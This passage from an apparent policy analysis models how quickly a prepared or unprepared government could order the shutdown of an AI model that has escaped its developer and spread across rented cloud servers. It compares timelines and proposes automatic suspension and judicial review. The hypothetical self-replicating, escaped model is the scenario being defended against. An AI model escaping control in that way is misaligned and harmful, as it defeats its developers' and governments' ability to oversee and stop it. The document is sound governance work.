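| A regulator prepares and issues the order | 60 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| **First binding order** | **Day 344** | **Day 75** | **Day 13** |

In the prepared country, the developer has 48 hours to report the escape, so the government knows by day 7. The lead agency takes over on day 8 because ministers had named it in advance. Its evaluators use their legal right of access, and by day 12 they certify that the model has met the trigger. On day 13 the agency orders the developer to stop the model and cloud companies to shut down the rented servers. The order lasts seven days unless a judge extends it, and ministers have 30 days to respond publicly to the evaluators' findings. If some of the servers are abroad, the agency needs another government's help, which a notification treaty or an emergency contact would make easier to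 get.

The emergency power alone saves 269 of the 331 days between the slowest and fastest cases. Reporting, expertise and a named lead agency save the other 62. Those 62 days may matter more than their share of the total, because a model that spreads by itself could do most of its damage in the first weeks. None of the six measures shortens the five days before the developer itself knows about the problem. Shortening that period would require closer monitoring of the developer's tests.

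A country that prefers not to create a standing emergency power could keep a draft bill ready instead. If officials needed three days to adapt it and legislators passed it in 14, the first order would come on day 30, provided the other preparations were in place. That is much later than day 13, but more than ten months earlier than if the country started from nothing.

The prepared case also assumes that an official signs the order as soon as the evidence arrives. If a minister hesitated for 60 days to protect a national company, the order would come on day 73, almost as late as with the emergency power alone. Legislators could prevent this by making the suspension start automatically when evaluators certify that the trigger has been met, and by requiring the minister to publish reasons for lifting it. A dangerous model would then stay suspended if the minister did nothing. A false alarm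 would also suspend a harmless model, so companies would need a quick route to a judge.
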